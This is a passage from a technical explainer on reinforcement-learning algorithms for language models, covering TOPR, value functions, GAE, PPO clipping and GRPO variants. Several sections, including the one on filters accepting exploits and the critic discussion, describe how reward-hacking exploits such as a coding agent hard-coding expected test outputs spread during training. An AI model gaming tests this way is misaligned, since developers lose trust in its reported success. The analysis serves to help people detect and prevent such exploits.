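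Training only on good answers avoids the problem but keeps the policy closer to the old data. Le Roux and colleagues' algorithm, TOPR, gives good answers the ordinary fine-tuning update and multiplies the update for bad answers by the importance ratio π(y)/μ(y), capped at 1. Once a bad answer is a tenth as likely as when the model wrote it, its update has a tenth of the weight. They prove that this objective has an upper limit, and that any fixed minimum weight on bad answers would remove that limit.

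On old samples, the baseline also generally changes the average gradient, because ∇log π is guaranteed to average to zero only over the policy's own samples. For plain REINFORCE on old data, a positive baseline pushes the policy away from μ and a negative one pulls it toward μ. With rewards of ±1, a baseline of c scales the gradient terms from good answers by 1 − c and those from bad answers by 1 + c, so c sets their relative weight. If half the answers are good, c = 0.8 gives them 10% of the total weight, while c = −1 removes the bad answers entirely.

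Le Roux and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B with 16 stored answers to each of 7,473 grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and no KL penalty. Plain REINFORCE improved at first, then collapsed until most of its answers no longer contained a readable result. TOPR kept improving and clearly beat training on correct answers alone. Accuracy peaked when correct answers made up about 10–20% of the total weight, and fell markedly above 50%. After several rounds of sampling and training, the model reached 79.6% accuracy when they kept only one correct answer per problem and filled the batch with wrong ones, compared with 75.4% when they selected answers at random.

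They also trained the 8B model to check solutions to harder problems. Its accuracy rose from 32.6% to 70.9%, and the share of unreadable verdicts fell from 34.2% to 0.9%. The cap on the importance ratio mattered less than the theory might suggest. Uncapped ratios did equally well under the default settings, which also limit the size of each gradient, but they failed when the researchers loosened that limit and raised the share of wrong answers to 60%.

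### What happens when the filter accepts exploits

If an agent's run passes the verifier without solving the task, it gets the same weight of 1 as a real success, and the model learns to imitate both. The policy gradient likewise doesn't distinguish undeserved scores from deserved ones. Since the model can learn exploits during this earlier stage, even though it is called supervised, developers who look for reward hacking only during reinforcement learning can miss them.

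How fast an exploit spreads depends on the filter. The next table applies three filters to the three-answer example, assuming unlimited samples in each round and a model that fits the selected data exactly. The exploiting answer starts at 1%.

| Selection rule | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every answer with a reward of at least 1 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
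| Weight each answer by its reward | 4.1% | 11.4% | 27.8% |
| Keep the best of 16 | 14.9% | 92.4% | Over 99.9% |

The threshold removes the weak answer but has no further effect, because it treats the honest and exploiting answers alike. Best-of-16 selects the exploit whenever it appears among the samples. True quality rises from 0.70 to 0.85 in the first round and drops to 0.08 in the second, so a developer who evaluated after one round would see only an improvement.

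The threshold is more harmful on difficult prompts. If 1% of the sampled answers are honest solutions, 1% are exploits, and the other 98% fail, half of the answers left after one round of filtering are exploits. If the model cannot solve the problem at all, every accepted answer is an exploit.

Balancing the data across prompts makes this worse. Suppose the model solves one prompt honestly half the time, and passes the checker on another 1% of the time, always by cheating. Honest answers outnumber exploits by 50 to 1 in a pooled dataset, but the ratio drops to 1 to 1 if each prompt gets equal weight. Chaudhry suggests limiting the number of accepted answers per prompt so that hard problems count for more, but this would also give more weight to exploits on problems the model can't solve.

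STaR and *CUA-Master* restart from the base model in each round, which discards the previous round's weights but not necessarily its mistakes. *CUA-Master* adds new runs to the existing training set, so an exploit accepted in the first round stays in the data for every later round unless someone removes it. Because the data is stored, developers can search the accepted runs for exploits before the model trains on them, and can filter the whole collection again when they find a flaw in the verifier.

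## Value functions and advantage estimation

Filtered fine-tuning and REINFORCE both give every token in an answer the same credit, whether or not it helped. To credit tokens separately, an algorithm has to estimate how much each one changed the expected result, which takes three quantities:

V(s) = average return when the policy continues from state s

Q(s, a) = average return when the next action is a and the policy continues after it

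A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V is the *value function*, Q is the *action-value function* and A is the *advantage*, Q − V. V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over actions drawn from the policy, so an action with a positive advantage does better than the policy's average from that state. In the three-answer example, where the whole answer is one action, V is the average proxy reward J, Q is the answer's own reward r, and the advantage is r − J. V and the advantages change as the policy changes, but the rewards stay fixed.

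V(s) depends only on the text before the token, so it is a valid baseline, and the policy gradient becomes

∇J = average of Σ_t A(s_t, a_t) · ∇log π(a_t|s_t)

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) note in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that weighting the policy gradient by the advantage function gives almost the lowest possible variance. The true advantages are unknown, so training has to estimate them.

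### The Bellman relation and the temporal-difference residual

The *Bellman relation* expresses the value of an action through the value of the state it leads to:

Q(s, a) = average over next states s′ of [ r + γ · V(s′) ]

Transitions in text are deterministic, so the average disappears. Writing s·a for the text s with the token a added, Q(s, a) = r + γ · V(s·a). With γ = 1 and no reward before the end, this simplifies further, as Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Critic More*, point out:

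Q(s, a) = V(s·a) and A(s, a) = V(s·a) − V(s)

A token's advantage is the change it makes in the expected score. If the policy would solve a problem 60% of the time from the current text but only 30% of the time after one more token, that token's advantage is −0.3. When an agent calls a tool, the reply can vary, so the expected score after the call is an average over the possible replies.

A *critic* is a network that learns to predict V. Writing V̂ for its predictions, the *temporal-difference residual* is

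δ_t = r_t + γ · V̂(s_{t+1}) − V̂(s_t)

At the last token, r_t is the answer's score, and V̂ after that token is 0 because no reward remains. If the critic is exactly right, δ_t equals the token's advantage on average.

### Generalized advantage estimation

A single residual relies on the critic's prediction one token later. An estimate can also wait two tokens or more before relying on the critic:

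Â^(1) = δ_t = r_t + γ · V̂(s_{t+1}) − V̂(s_t)

Â^(2) = δ_t + γ · δ_{t+1} = r_t + γ · r_{t+1} + γ² · V̂(s_{t+2}) − V̂(s_t)

In the second line, the prediction for s_{t+1} is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. In longer sums, all the intermediate predictions cancel the same way, so a sum that reaches the end of the answer leaves only the actual return minus V̂(s_t).

*Generalized advantage estimation* (GAE) takes a weighted average of all these estimates, with weights that shrink by a factor λ between 0 and 1:

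Â_t = (1 − λ) · ( Â^(1) + λ · Â^(2) + λ² · Â^(3) + … )

Every estimate contains δ_t, so its total weight is (1 − λ)(1 + λ + λ² + …) = 1. Every estimate but the first contains γ · δ_{t+1}, which gives that residual a weight of γλ. Continuing in this way yields

Â_t = δ_t + γλ · δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² · δ_{t+2} + …

A program computes this backwards from the last token, using Â_t = δ_t + γλ · Â_{t+1}.

For example, a critic might predict values of 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8 before the four tokens of an answer that receives a final reward of 1, with γ = 1.

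| Token | Prediction before it | Residual (λ = 0) | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3 | 0.36 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.2 |

According to the critic, the second token was a mistake that the third repaired. Training makes the second token less likely with λ = 0, but more likely with λ = 0.95 or 1 because this particular answer succeeded. The second token's estimated advantage changes sign at λ = 0.5.

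The larger λ gives noisier estimates, but they are still correct on average. If the critic is right that 30% of continuations succeed after the second token, then λ = 1 gives that token an advantage of +0.4 in 30% of samples and −0.6 in the other 70%, which averages to −0.3. With λ = 0, every sample gives −0.3. If the critic is wrong and 70% of continuations actually succeed, the true advantage is +0.1. λ = 1 still gives this on average, while λ = 0 gives −0.3 no matter how many samples the program draws.

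The choice of λ trades bias against variance. Schulman and colleagues prove that λ = 1 adds no bias to the gradient, however inaccurate the critic, while a λ below 1 adds bias only if the critic is inaccurate. A discount factor γ below 1 biases the gradient even with a perfect critic. They consider bias the worse problem because more samples reduce variance, but a biased algorithm can still settle on a poor policy however many it gets. When they trained simulated robots to walk, λ between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best, and λ = 0 performed poorly.

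Lambert gives λ = 0.95 as a common default for language models too. With this setting, the final reward has little direct effect on the advantages of early tokens in a long answer. Its weight is only 0.6% for a token 100 positions before the end, so that token's advantage comes almost entirely from the critic's predictions.

### Building and training a critic

Developers usually build the critic from a copy of the fine-tuned model or the reward model, with an output layer that gives a single number at each position. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the standard algorithm with a critic, trains this network alongside the policy by minimizing

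Loss = average over tokens of ( V̂(s_t) − G_t )²

where G_t is the return that the sampled answer actually earned from that point. In classic RLHF, this return already has the KL penalties subtracted. Each sample supplies only one outcome, but the average outcome minimizes squared error. If the same text leads to a reward of 1 three times in ten and 0 otherwise, the best prediction is 0.3.

The advantages have to be computed with the critic as it was before it trained on the same answers. In the extreme case Schulman and colleagues describe, the critic has memorized the batch, so every residual is zero and the policy learns nothing.

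Training a critic as large as the policy roughly doubles the memory needed. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) puts the extra memory at 112 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model, or 16 bytes per weight, because the optimizer stores extra numbers for each weight. This is one reason many developers switched to GRPO, which uses its group average instead of a critic. Some large projects still use a critic. *T1* (2026) describes a terminal agent trained with a second 122-billion-parameter network as its critic. The two networks take turns on the same chips, and the critic trains for one pass over a set of tasks before the policy's first update.

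### Value functions, reward models and process reward models

A critic and a reward model can share an architecture and even starting weights, but they estimate different quantities. A *process reward model*, which scores the individual steps of an answer, differs from both.

| | Reward model | Process reward model | Value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it scores | A complete answer | One step of an answer | An unfinished answer |
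| What the number means | How good the answer is | How good the step is | The expected final score if the current policy continues |
| Correct output changes with the policy | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Role in training | Defines the goal | Adds to the goal | Helps estimate the gradient |

Process reward models and value functions are not always distinct. Some developers label steps for a process reward model by sampling continuations from each step and counting how many succeed, so the labels estimate the value function of the policy that generated the continuations.

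For reward hacking, it matters that a value function predicts the proxy reward rather than true quality. Suppose a coding agent with a 10% chance of passing the tests starts to hard-code the expected outputs, raising its chance to 90%. A good process reward model would give that step a low score, but an accurate critic would raise its prediction from 0.1 to 0.9. With λ = 0, the tokens that began the exploit would then get an advantage of +0.8. Better credit assignment can therefore help a policy learn an exploit faster, as it can with an honest solution.

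### How accurate critics are

With text, researchers can check a critic directly by returning to any point in an answer and having the policy continue from there many times. The average score of those continuations is a *Monte Carlo estimate* of V. Kazemnejad and colleagues used 256 continuations per point to test critics on mathematics problems. The critic of a 7-billion-parameter model started with low accuracy and improved until 65% of its predictions were within 0.05 of the estimate. But for most of training, it was little better than chance at identifying the highest-value step among five sampled next steps.

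Yet these critics looked well trained by the usual measure, *explained variance*:

EV = 1 − Var(R − V̂) / Var(R)

Here R is the final reward. Explained variance is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0 for one that always predicts the average reward. The critics scored between 0.7 and 0.9, but a critic can score that high without distinguishing any step from another within an answer. Suppose the policy solves half of the prompts 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that recognizes the type of prompt and predicts 0.95 or 0.05 at every token of the answer has an explained variance of 0.81.

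Later work found this pattern in trained critics. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, call it *value flattening*: Monte Carlo estimates jump at certain steps of an answer while the critic's predictions barely change. During PPO training, the critic got better at telling successful answers from failed ones, but its predictions varied less within each answer. In *TPPO* (2026), critics predicted the direction of a change correctly 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last, no better than chance.

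Li and colleagues trace part of the problem to the loss. When the only reward R comes at the end, every token in an answer has the same target, and the average loss over its T tokens splits into two parts:

(1/T) · Σ_t (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) · Σ_t (v_t − v̄)²

Here v_t is the prediction at token t and v̄ is the average prediction. The second part penalizes any variation within the answer. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the true values would still minimize the loss, since different continuations of the same text have different outcomes. The penalty can therefore explain flat predictions only together with the limits of real training. The paper also attributes flat predictions to neighbouring states differing by one token and producing nearly identical updates.

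Their remedy trains the critic only at 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each answer, plus one position near the end of long answers. For a 4-billion-parameter model, this raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 37.6% with ordinary PPO to 45.6%, compared with 39.3% for GRPO. For an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose only from 48.5% to 50.5%. Training at three random positions gave the smaller model 36.6%, so the spacing seems to matter more than using fewer positions.

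Kazemnejad and colleagues' VinePPO drops the critic and uses Monte Carlo estimates during training as well, with nine continuations from each reasoning step. Each update took up to twice as long as PPO's for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in less total time, by a factor of 1.5 for the larger model and 3 for the smaller. The two methods differed only in how they estimated values, so this is good evidence that the critic limited PPO's performance. However, the extra continuations take more compute as answers get longer, and these experiments used fairly short solutions.

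### What a wrong critic does to the policy

With λ = 1, a bad critic only adds noise, but it can add enough to be worse than having no critic. If explained variance is negative, subtracting the prediction leaves more variance than subtracting a constant would. *EVPO* (2026) reports that the sign of explained variance reliably predicts whether a critic helps or hurts. Methods that subtract one prediction from another need a more accurate critic. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) credits each segment of a tool-using agent's run with the change in predicted value. Its method overtook a PPO baseline at about the point where the critic's explained variance passed 0.60.

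With λ below 1, errors in the critic can also push the policy toward behaviour that the reward does not favour. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, using PPO with λ = 0.95 and a critic initialised from a reward model. The answers became much shorter and accuracy fell, although the checking program's score did not depend on length.

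This happened because the critic was initialized from a reward model, which learns to score text only at the end of an answer. It tended to give lower scores at earlier positions, where the answer was less complete, so its predictions rose along the answer and the residuals were positive on average. Early tokens had more of these residuals ahead of them and received larger advantages than late ones, so training favoured short answers. A researcher who saw only that answers were getting shorter might have wrongly concluded that the reward was higher for short answers.

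Yuan and colleagues fixed this by first training the critic on answers from a frozen policy until its predictions settled. They also used separate values of λ for the critic and the policy. They set λ = 1 for the critic because a lower value bases its training targets partly on its own predictions and makes the final reward count for less at tokens further from it. In their shorter-context runs, accuracy on AIME was 5.6% with the original PPO, 35.8% with GRPO and 41.9% with both changes. For the policy, λ = 0.99 and 0.95 gave 41.9% and 41.3%, but λ = 1 gave only 29.4%, so relying partly on the improved critic helped despite the bias. They argue that using separate values adds no bias, but their derivation removes the critic only where it serves as a baseline. The critic's predictions still replace later rewards, so the policy's gradient is unbiased only if those predictions are accurate.

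Wen and colleagues go furthest and set λ = 0 for many updates. The policy continues an unfinished proof for up to 10,000 tokens, and the critic's prediction at that point replaces the final reward. The critic is the same network as the policy, prompted to estimate the chance of success in steps of 0.1. These updates reinforce anything the critic overrates, even if the finished proof would have scored badly. They therefore rely on the critic only for problems where its recent error is small, and give it a correct solution when they have one.

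With these precautions, a 4-billion-parameter model passed GRPO's best score of 18.5% on a set of olympiad proofs while using 2.5 times less computation to generate text, and it eventually reached 20.6%. When the researchers trusted the critic on every problem as soon as its overall error was low, the score fell from 13.6% to 13.1% within ten updates, while a comparable run that still checked each problem reached 15.3%. They also ran a quarter of the trusted problems to completion to compare the critic's predictions with real scores. Without those audits, training was slightly less stable and peaked at 18.7%.

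## PPO: reusing samples and limiting the size of each update

The policy gradient is correct on average only for answers from the current policy, and writing those answers takes most of the compute in training. In a typical run in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), 64 of the 80 chips wrote answers and only 16 updated the weights. Developers therefore make several updates from each batch of answers. Lambert's *Lecture 4* describes two ways to do this. Developers can split the batch into minibatches and update after each one, as DeepSeek-AI did for R1-Zero, or go through the whole batch more than once. Either way, every update after the first uses answers from an older policy.

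In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) report that repeating the ordinary policy-gradient update on old samples often damages the policy. They introduced PPO, which reweights the old samples and removes the incentive to move far from the policy that generated them.

### Importance ratios

*Importance sampling* estimates an average under one distribution using samples from another. If π_old is the policy that wrote the answers, then for any quantity f(y)

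average over π of f(y) = Σ_y π_old(y) · [π(y)/π_old(y)] · f(y) = average over π_old of ρ(y) · f(y)

The *importance ratio* ρ = π/π_old doubles the weight of an answer that has become twice as likely. In the three-answer example, the first update changed the probabilities from 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01 to 0.7754, 0.2152 and 0.0094, so the ratios are 1.108, 0.742 and 0.94. Reweighting the reference model's answers gives an average reward of 0.70 × 1.108 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.94 × 3 = 0.80, the same average the new policy would get on fresh samples.

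The correction is right on average, but it gets noisier as the policies diverge. Once the policy gives the exploiting answer half the time, that answer's ratio is 50, so each of its rare appearances in the reference model's samples counts fifty times. Long answers make this worse because their tokens' ratios multiply. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 21,000 times as likely.

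PPO avoids these huge numbers by using a separate ratio for each token, ρ_t = π(a_t|s_t)/π_old(a_t|s_t). This ratio corrects for the change in that token's probability, but not for the change in the probability of the text before it.

### The trust region

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, worked out how much this shortcut can cost. The new policy's average return is exactly

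J(π) = J(π_old) + average over rollouts from π of Σ_t γ^t · A_old(s_t, a_t)

where A_old is the advantage under the old policy. Token-level ratios give a *surrogate* that needs only old rollouts:

S(π) = J(π_old) + average over rollouts from π_old of Σ_t γ^t · ρ_t · A_old(s_t, a_t)

At π = π_old, the two have the same value and the same gradient. A small enough step that raises S therefore also raises J, but this doesn't tell a developer how small the step has to be. The paper's main theorem answers that with a penalty:

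J(π) ≥ S(π) − C · (largest KL divergence from π_old to π in any state), where C = 4γ · A_max / (1 − γ)²

A_max is the largest absolute advantage. Both sides of the bound are equal at the old policy, so any policy that raises the right-hand side must also have a higher return. In practice, the guarantee allows only tiny steps, since C is 39,600 times A_max at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1, the usual setting for language models, C is infinite, so this form of the bound provides no guarantee.

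Their practical algorithm, TRPO, drops the penalty and instead maximizes the surrogate while keeping the average KL divergence from π_old to π below a fixed limit δ. The policies within that limit form the *trust region*, where the surrogate is still reliable. Enforcing the limit requires a fairly complicated calculation at every update. PPO replaces that calculation with a modified objective that ordinary gradient steps can optimize.

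### PPO's clipped objective

For each token, PPO maximizes

min( ρ_t · Â_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â_t )

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint. With ε = 0.2, a common choice, the range is 0.8 to 1.2. The table shows all six combinations of advantage sign and ratio region.

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Objective (the smaller) | Effect of the gradient |
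|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Raises the token's probability |
| +1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | Raises the token's probability |
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |
| −1 | 1.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 | Lowers the token's probability |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Lowers the token's probability |

The gradient is zero when a good token has already become over 20% more likely than before, or a bad token over 20% less likely. In both cases the objective is constant, so a small change to the weights doesn't affect it. When a token has moved in the wrong direction, the gradient is nonzero and can correct it. This asymmetry comes from taking the smaller of the two terms. With the clipped term alone, a good token whose ratio had fallen to 0.7 would get no gradient to raise it again.

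The last row has no upper limit, so a bad token with a ratio of 10 gets ten times the usual push. *Towards Better Training Signal* (Huang, Liu and Chen, 2026) instead drops a token's gradient when the product of ratio and advantage is too large in either direction. On four mathematics benchmarks, its best scores beat PPO's by 1.6 to 4.0 percentage points and GRPO's by 0.6 to 1.5.

On the first update after sampling, every ratio equals 1 and no token is clipped. Since ∇ρ_t = ρ_t · ∇log π(a_t|s_t), the gradient of ρ_t · Â_t is then

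1 · Â_t · ∇log π(a_t|s_t)

which is the ordinary policy gradient. A developer who makes one update per batch and then samples again is running REINFORCE with a critic, even if the software calls it PPO, and changing ε has no effect.

The limit matters a great deal with repeated updates. The PPO paper compared objectives on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Without a limit, the average score was −0.39, largely because of a very low score on one task. Clipping averaged 0.76 with ε = 0.1, 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and 0.70 with ε = 0.3. The best KL penalty averaged 0.74.

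### What clipping leaves unlimited

Clipping removes the incentive to move a ratio further outside the range, but it doesn't keep the ratio inside. A token with a ratio of 1.19 still gets its full gradient, and one large step could carry the ratio to 1.4. The token's own gradient is then zero, so it can't move the ratio back, and updates for other tokens can push the ratio further because all tokens share the same weights. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO*, therefore do not count clipping in PPO and GRPO as a trust-region constraint.

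Even within the clipping range, the same ratio can correspond to very different changes in the policy. A 20% increase could take a token's probability from 0.1% to 0.12%, or from 80% to 96%. If the other tokens' probabilities shrink in proportion, the KL divergence is about 10,000 times larger in the second case.

Developers can monitor the *clip fraction*, the share of tokens whose ratios fall outside the limits. Lambert's rule of thumb is that 0% means clipping never takes effect and more than 50% means the policy is changing too fast.

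### Clipping and the KL penalty to the reference model

Clipping is easy to confuse with the KL penalty used in RLHF, since both keep the policy close to an earlier one. They use different starting points:

| | Compares the policy with | When that comparison point changes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO's clipping | The policy that wrote the batch | With every new batch |
| TRPO's KL limit | The policy that wrote the batch | With every new batch |
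| RLHF's KL penalty | The reference model | Usually never |

The PPO paper tests a different KL penalty, whose weight is also called β, which adds to the confusion. This penalty measures how far the new policy is from the one that generated the batch. The algorithm doubles β when an update moves the policy too far and halves it when an update moves it too little.

Clipping limits how much the policy changes in each batch, but not how much it changes over many batches, because the limit is measured from the policy at the start of each batch. Suppose each batch multiplies the exploiting answer's probability by 1.2. The probability then climbs from 1% to over 90% in 25 batches, and no single batch exceeds the limit. The KL penalty grows throughout because the reference model still gives the answer a probability of only 1%.

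Speed can still affect reward hacking. Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, trained Llama-3-8B against a reward model and changed only the limit on each update. In place of clipping, they subtracted a penalty:

ρ_t · Â_t − ( |Â_t| / 2ε ) · (ρ_t − 1)²

This expression peaks at the edge of PPO's range and decreases beyond it, so training moves a ratio that overshoots back toward the edge. A judge model then compared the trained models' answers with another model's on the AlpacaEval benchmark. The benchmark also reports a win rate adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers.

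| Training | Win rate | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| Clipping | 18.2% | 7.3% |
| Clipping, no KL penalty | 16.4% | 8.2% |
| Quadratic penalty | 17.1% | 11.3% |
| Quadratic penalty, no KL penalty | 16.1% | 11.6% |

With clipping, answers grew longer as the reward rose, and most of the improvement disappeared after the length adjustment. Removing the KL penalty made little difference by comparison, at least when the penalty was set to the software's default strength. But the quadratic penalty also slowed training, so part of its advantage may come from optimizing the reward less. The experiment covers one model and one reward model with default settings.

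### Stale samples in current systems

The number of passes over a batch has a practical limit. Lambert gives two to six as typical. When Çağatan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics with GRPO, training became unstable at about eight passes and collapsed by sixteen in most configurations. Neither splitting a batch into as many as eight minibatches nor making four passes caused a collapse on its own, but combining them could, so the two sources of staleness add up.

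Large systems introduce a third source by generating answers and updating weights at the same time. Reasoning answers vary widely in length, so most chips sit idle if they all have to wait for the slowest answer in a batch. In *asynchronous* training, some chips generate answers continuously while others train. Khatri and colleagues used a version called PipelineRL, which sends new weights to the generating chips after every update, even in the middle of an answer. The beginning and end of one answer can therefore come from different policies. The training chips pause if they get too many updates ahead of the generating chips, and limits of four and eight updates worked equally well. PipelineRL reached a similar final accuracy with much less compute than alternating between generation and training.

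Samples can be off-policy even when the weights are identical. The program that writes answers and the program that trains usually perform the same calculation with different numerical precision and in a different order, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. If the ratio uses the probabilities recorded during writing, it combines both effects:

π_trainer,new / π_sampler,old = (π_trainer,new / π_trainer,old) · (π_trainer,old / π_sampler,old)

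The first factor measures how much the policy has changed since sampling, and the second measures the mismatch between programs. Because of the second factor, the ratio isn't exactly 1 even on the first update.

A common remedy is a *truncated importance weight*, min(ρ, C). If the sampler gave a token a probability of 1% and the trainer gives it 5%, the ratio ρ is 5, but a cap of C = 2 reduces the weight to 2. The cap limits the noise but introduces a small bias. Lambert notes that, unlike PPO's clipping, the cap restricts the ratio only from above. The alternative is to reduce the mismatch itself. Khatri and colleagues did this by having both programs compute the network's last layer in 32-bit precision, which raised the accuracy that training was approaching from 52% to 61%.

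### DAPO, GSPO and CISPO

Several newer algorithms keep GRPO's way of computing advantages but change what happens to the ratio.

| Method | Ratio | Limit | A good token or answer above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, GRPO | One per token | Typically 0.8 to 1.2 | The token gets no gradient |
| DAPO | One per token | Typically 0.8 to 1.28 | The token gets no gradient |
| GSPO | One per answer | A range around 1 | The whole answer gets no gradient |
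| CISPO | One per token | A cap on the weight | The token keeps a gradient, with the capped weight |

DAPO raises only the upper limit, a change called *clip-higher*. A token with a probability of 80% would have to rise to 96% to reach a ratio of 1.2, while a token at 1% would only have to rise to 1.2%, so the upper limit mostly holds back rare tokens. Raising it lets the probability of unusual but useful steps increase more in each update, but also that of exploits. If the exploiting answer's probability grew by a factor of 1.28 per batch, it would pass 90% after 19 batches instead of 25.

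The benefit of clip-higher seems to depend on the model. Wu and colleagues compared the two rules on competition mathematics, keeping the rest of the algorithm unchanged. Clip-higher raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 24.8% to 31.4% but lowered that of Qwen3-1.7B from 20.2% to 18.1%. The smaller model also did worse with clip-higher when they repeated the experiment three times. Choosing the best symmetric ε for the smaller model raised its accuracy to 22.6%, so some of the difference between published rules may be due to tuning.

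GSPO (group sequence policy optimization) uses the geometric mean of an answer's T token ratios:

s = (ρ_1 · ρ_2 · … · ρ_T)^(1/T)

Suppose a good answer has token ratios of 1.5, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.8. PPO would drop the first token's gradient. In GSPO, s is 1.02 for the whole answer. If that is within the limits, all four tokens keep their gradients, weighted by 1.02. Otherwise, all four gradients are dropped. Averaging keeps s close to 1, so developers often set much tighter limits than PPO's, and even 1.02 can exceed them. Taking the root stops s from becoming extremely large or small for long answers, but s is then no longer the true importance ratio. In the earlier example of 1,000 tokens that each became 1% likelier, s is 1.01 and the true ratio is about 21,000.

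Developers often choose GSPO for *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) explains that a small update can change which subnetworks handle a token, causing a mismatch that can make training collapse. Averaging over the whole answer reduces the effect of these changes. However, *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) argues that a single ratio hides differences between tokens and often requires tight limits that slow learning.

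The reweighting may contribute little. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with GSPO, once with the weight s and once without it, with clipping in both runs. The learning curves mostly overlapped, which suggests GSPO works mainly by excluding answers whose probabilities have changed too much.

CISPO (clipped importance sampling policy optimization) treats the capped ratio as a fixed number and multiplies it by the ordinary policy gradient:

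min(ρ_t, c) · Â_t · ∇log π(a_t|s_t)

The cap c limits each token's weight without removing its gradient. Rare tokens that begin an important reasoning step therefore keep contributing to the update after their probability has jumped. But CISPO lacks PPO's stopping point, so repeated updates on one batch can keep raising the same token's probability.

### Comparing the rules at scale

Khatri and colleagues compared these rules on an 8-billion-parameter model that solved mathematics problems, as part of a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. For each method, they fitted a curve to accuracy R as a function of training compute K:

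R(K) = R_0 + (R_max − R_0) / (1 + (K_mid/K)^B)

R_0 is the starting accuracy and R_max is the ceiling the curve approaches. K_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain, and a larger B means a steeper rise. The fit gives separate estimates of how quickly a method learns and how high its accuracy ends up.

In the first round of tests, GSPO and CISPO had clearly higher ceilings than DAPO, and CISPO did slightly better than GSPO late in training. The researchers then combined CISPO with their other best choices, including the 32-bit last layer, and tested switching back to DAPO's rule. The ceiling stayed within the 0.02 margin of error, but B fell from 2.01 to 1.77, so DAPO needed more compute to reach it. They still preferred CISPO because it was also less sensitive to the choice of limit.

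The clipping rule thus mattered most when the rest of the system was less stable. Khatri and colleagues found that the precision fix helped GRPO and DAPO considerably, which may explain why DAPO caught up. These experiments used an automatic checker to measure accuracy on held-out problems from the training dataset, so they don't show which rule makes a model more likely to exploit a flawed reward.

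## GRPO and other methods that compare answers to the same prompt

Instead of training a critic, developers can sample several answers to the same prompt and use their average reward as the baseline. The drawback is that every token in an answer gets the same advantage, because the average estimates the expected reward from the prompt, not from later points in the answer.

### The leave-one-out baseline

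Because a baseline must not depend on the sampled answer, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each of G answers with the average of the other G − 1:

A_i = r_i − b_i, where b_i = (1/(G − 1)) · Σ_{j≠i} r_j

If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, each good answer has a baseline of 1/3 and an advantage of +2/3. Each bad one has a baseline of 2/3 and an advantage of −2/3.

### The GRPO advantage and objective

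Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced GRPO to avoid the memory cost of a critic and the difficulty of making it accurate at every token when only the last one earns a reward. GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

Â_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

It then uses this advantage for every token of answer i in PPO's clipped objective:

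J = (1/G) · Σ_i (1/T_i) · Σ_t [ min( ρ_{i,t} · Â_i, clip(ρ_{i,t}, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â_i ) − β · KL_{i,t} ]

T_i is the number of tokens in answer i, ρ_{i,t} is the importance ratio of its t-th token, and the last term penalizes KL divergence from the reference model. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question and raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. They made only one update per batch, so clipping had no effect.

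GRPO's average includes the answer's own reward, but this changes the advantage only by a constant factor. The rewards in the group add up to r_i + (G − 1) · b_i, so

r_i − mean = r_i − [r_i + (G − 1) · b_i]/G = ((G − 1)/G) · (r_i − b_i)

Subtracting the group's mean reward from an answer's reward and multiplying by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of answers, gives the RLOO advantage. With eight answers the factor is 8/7, which a slightly different learning rate would offset. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed a variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its advantage is the same as RLOO's except for this factor.

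### Two groups of eight

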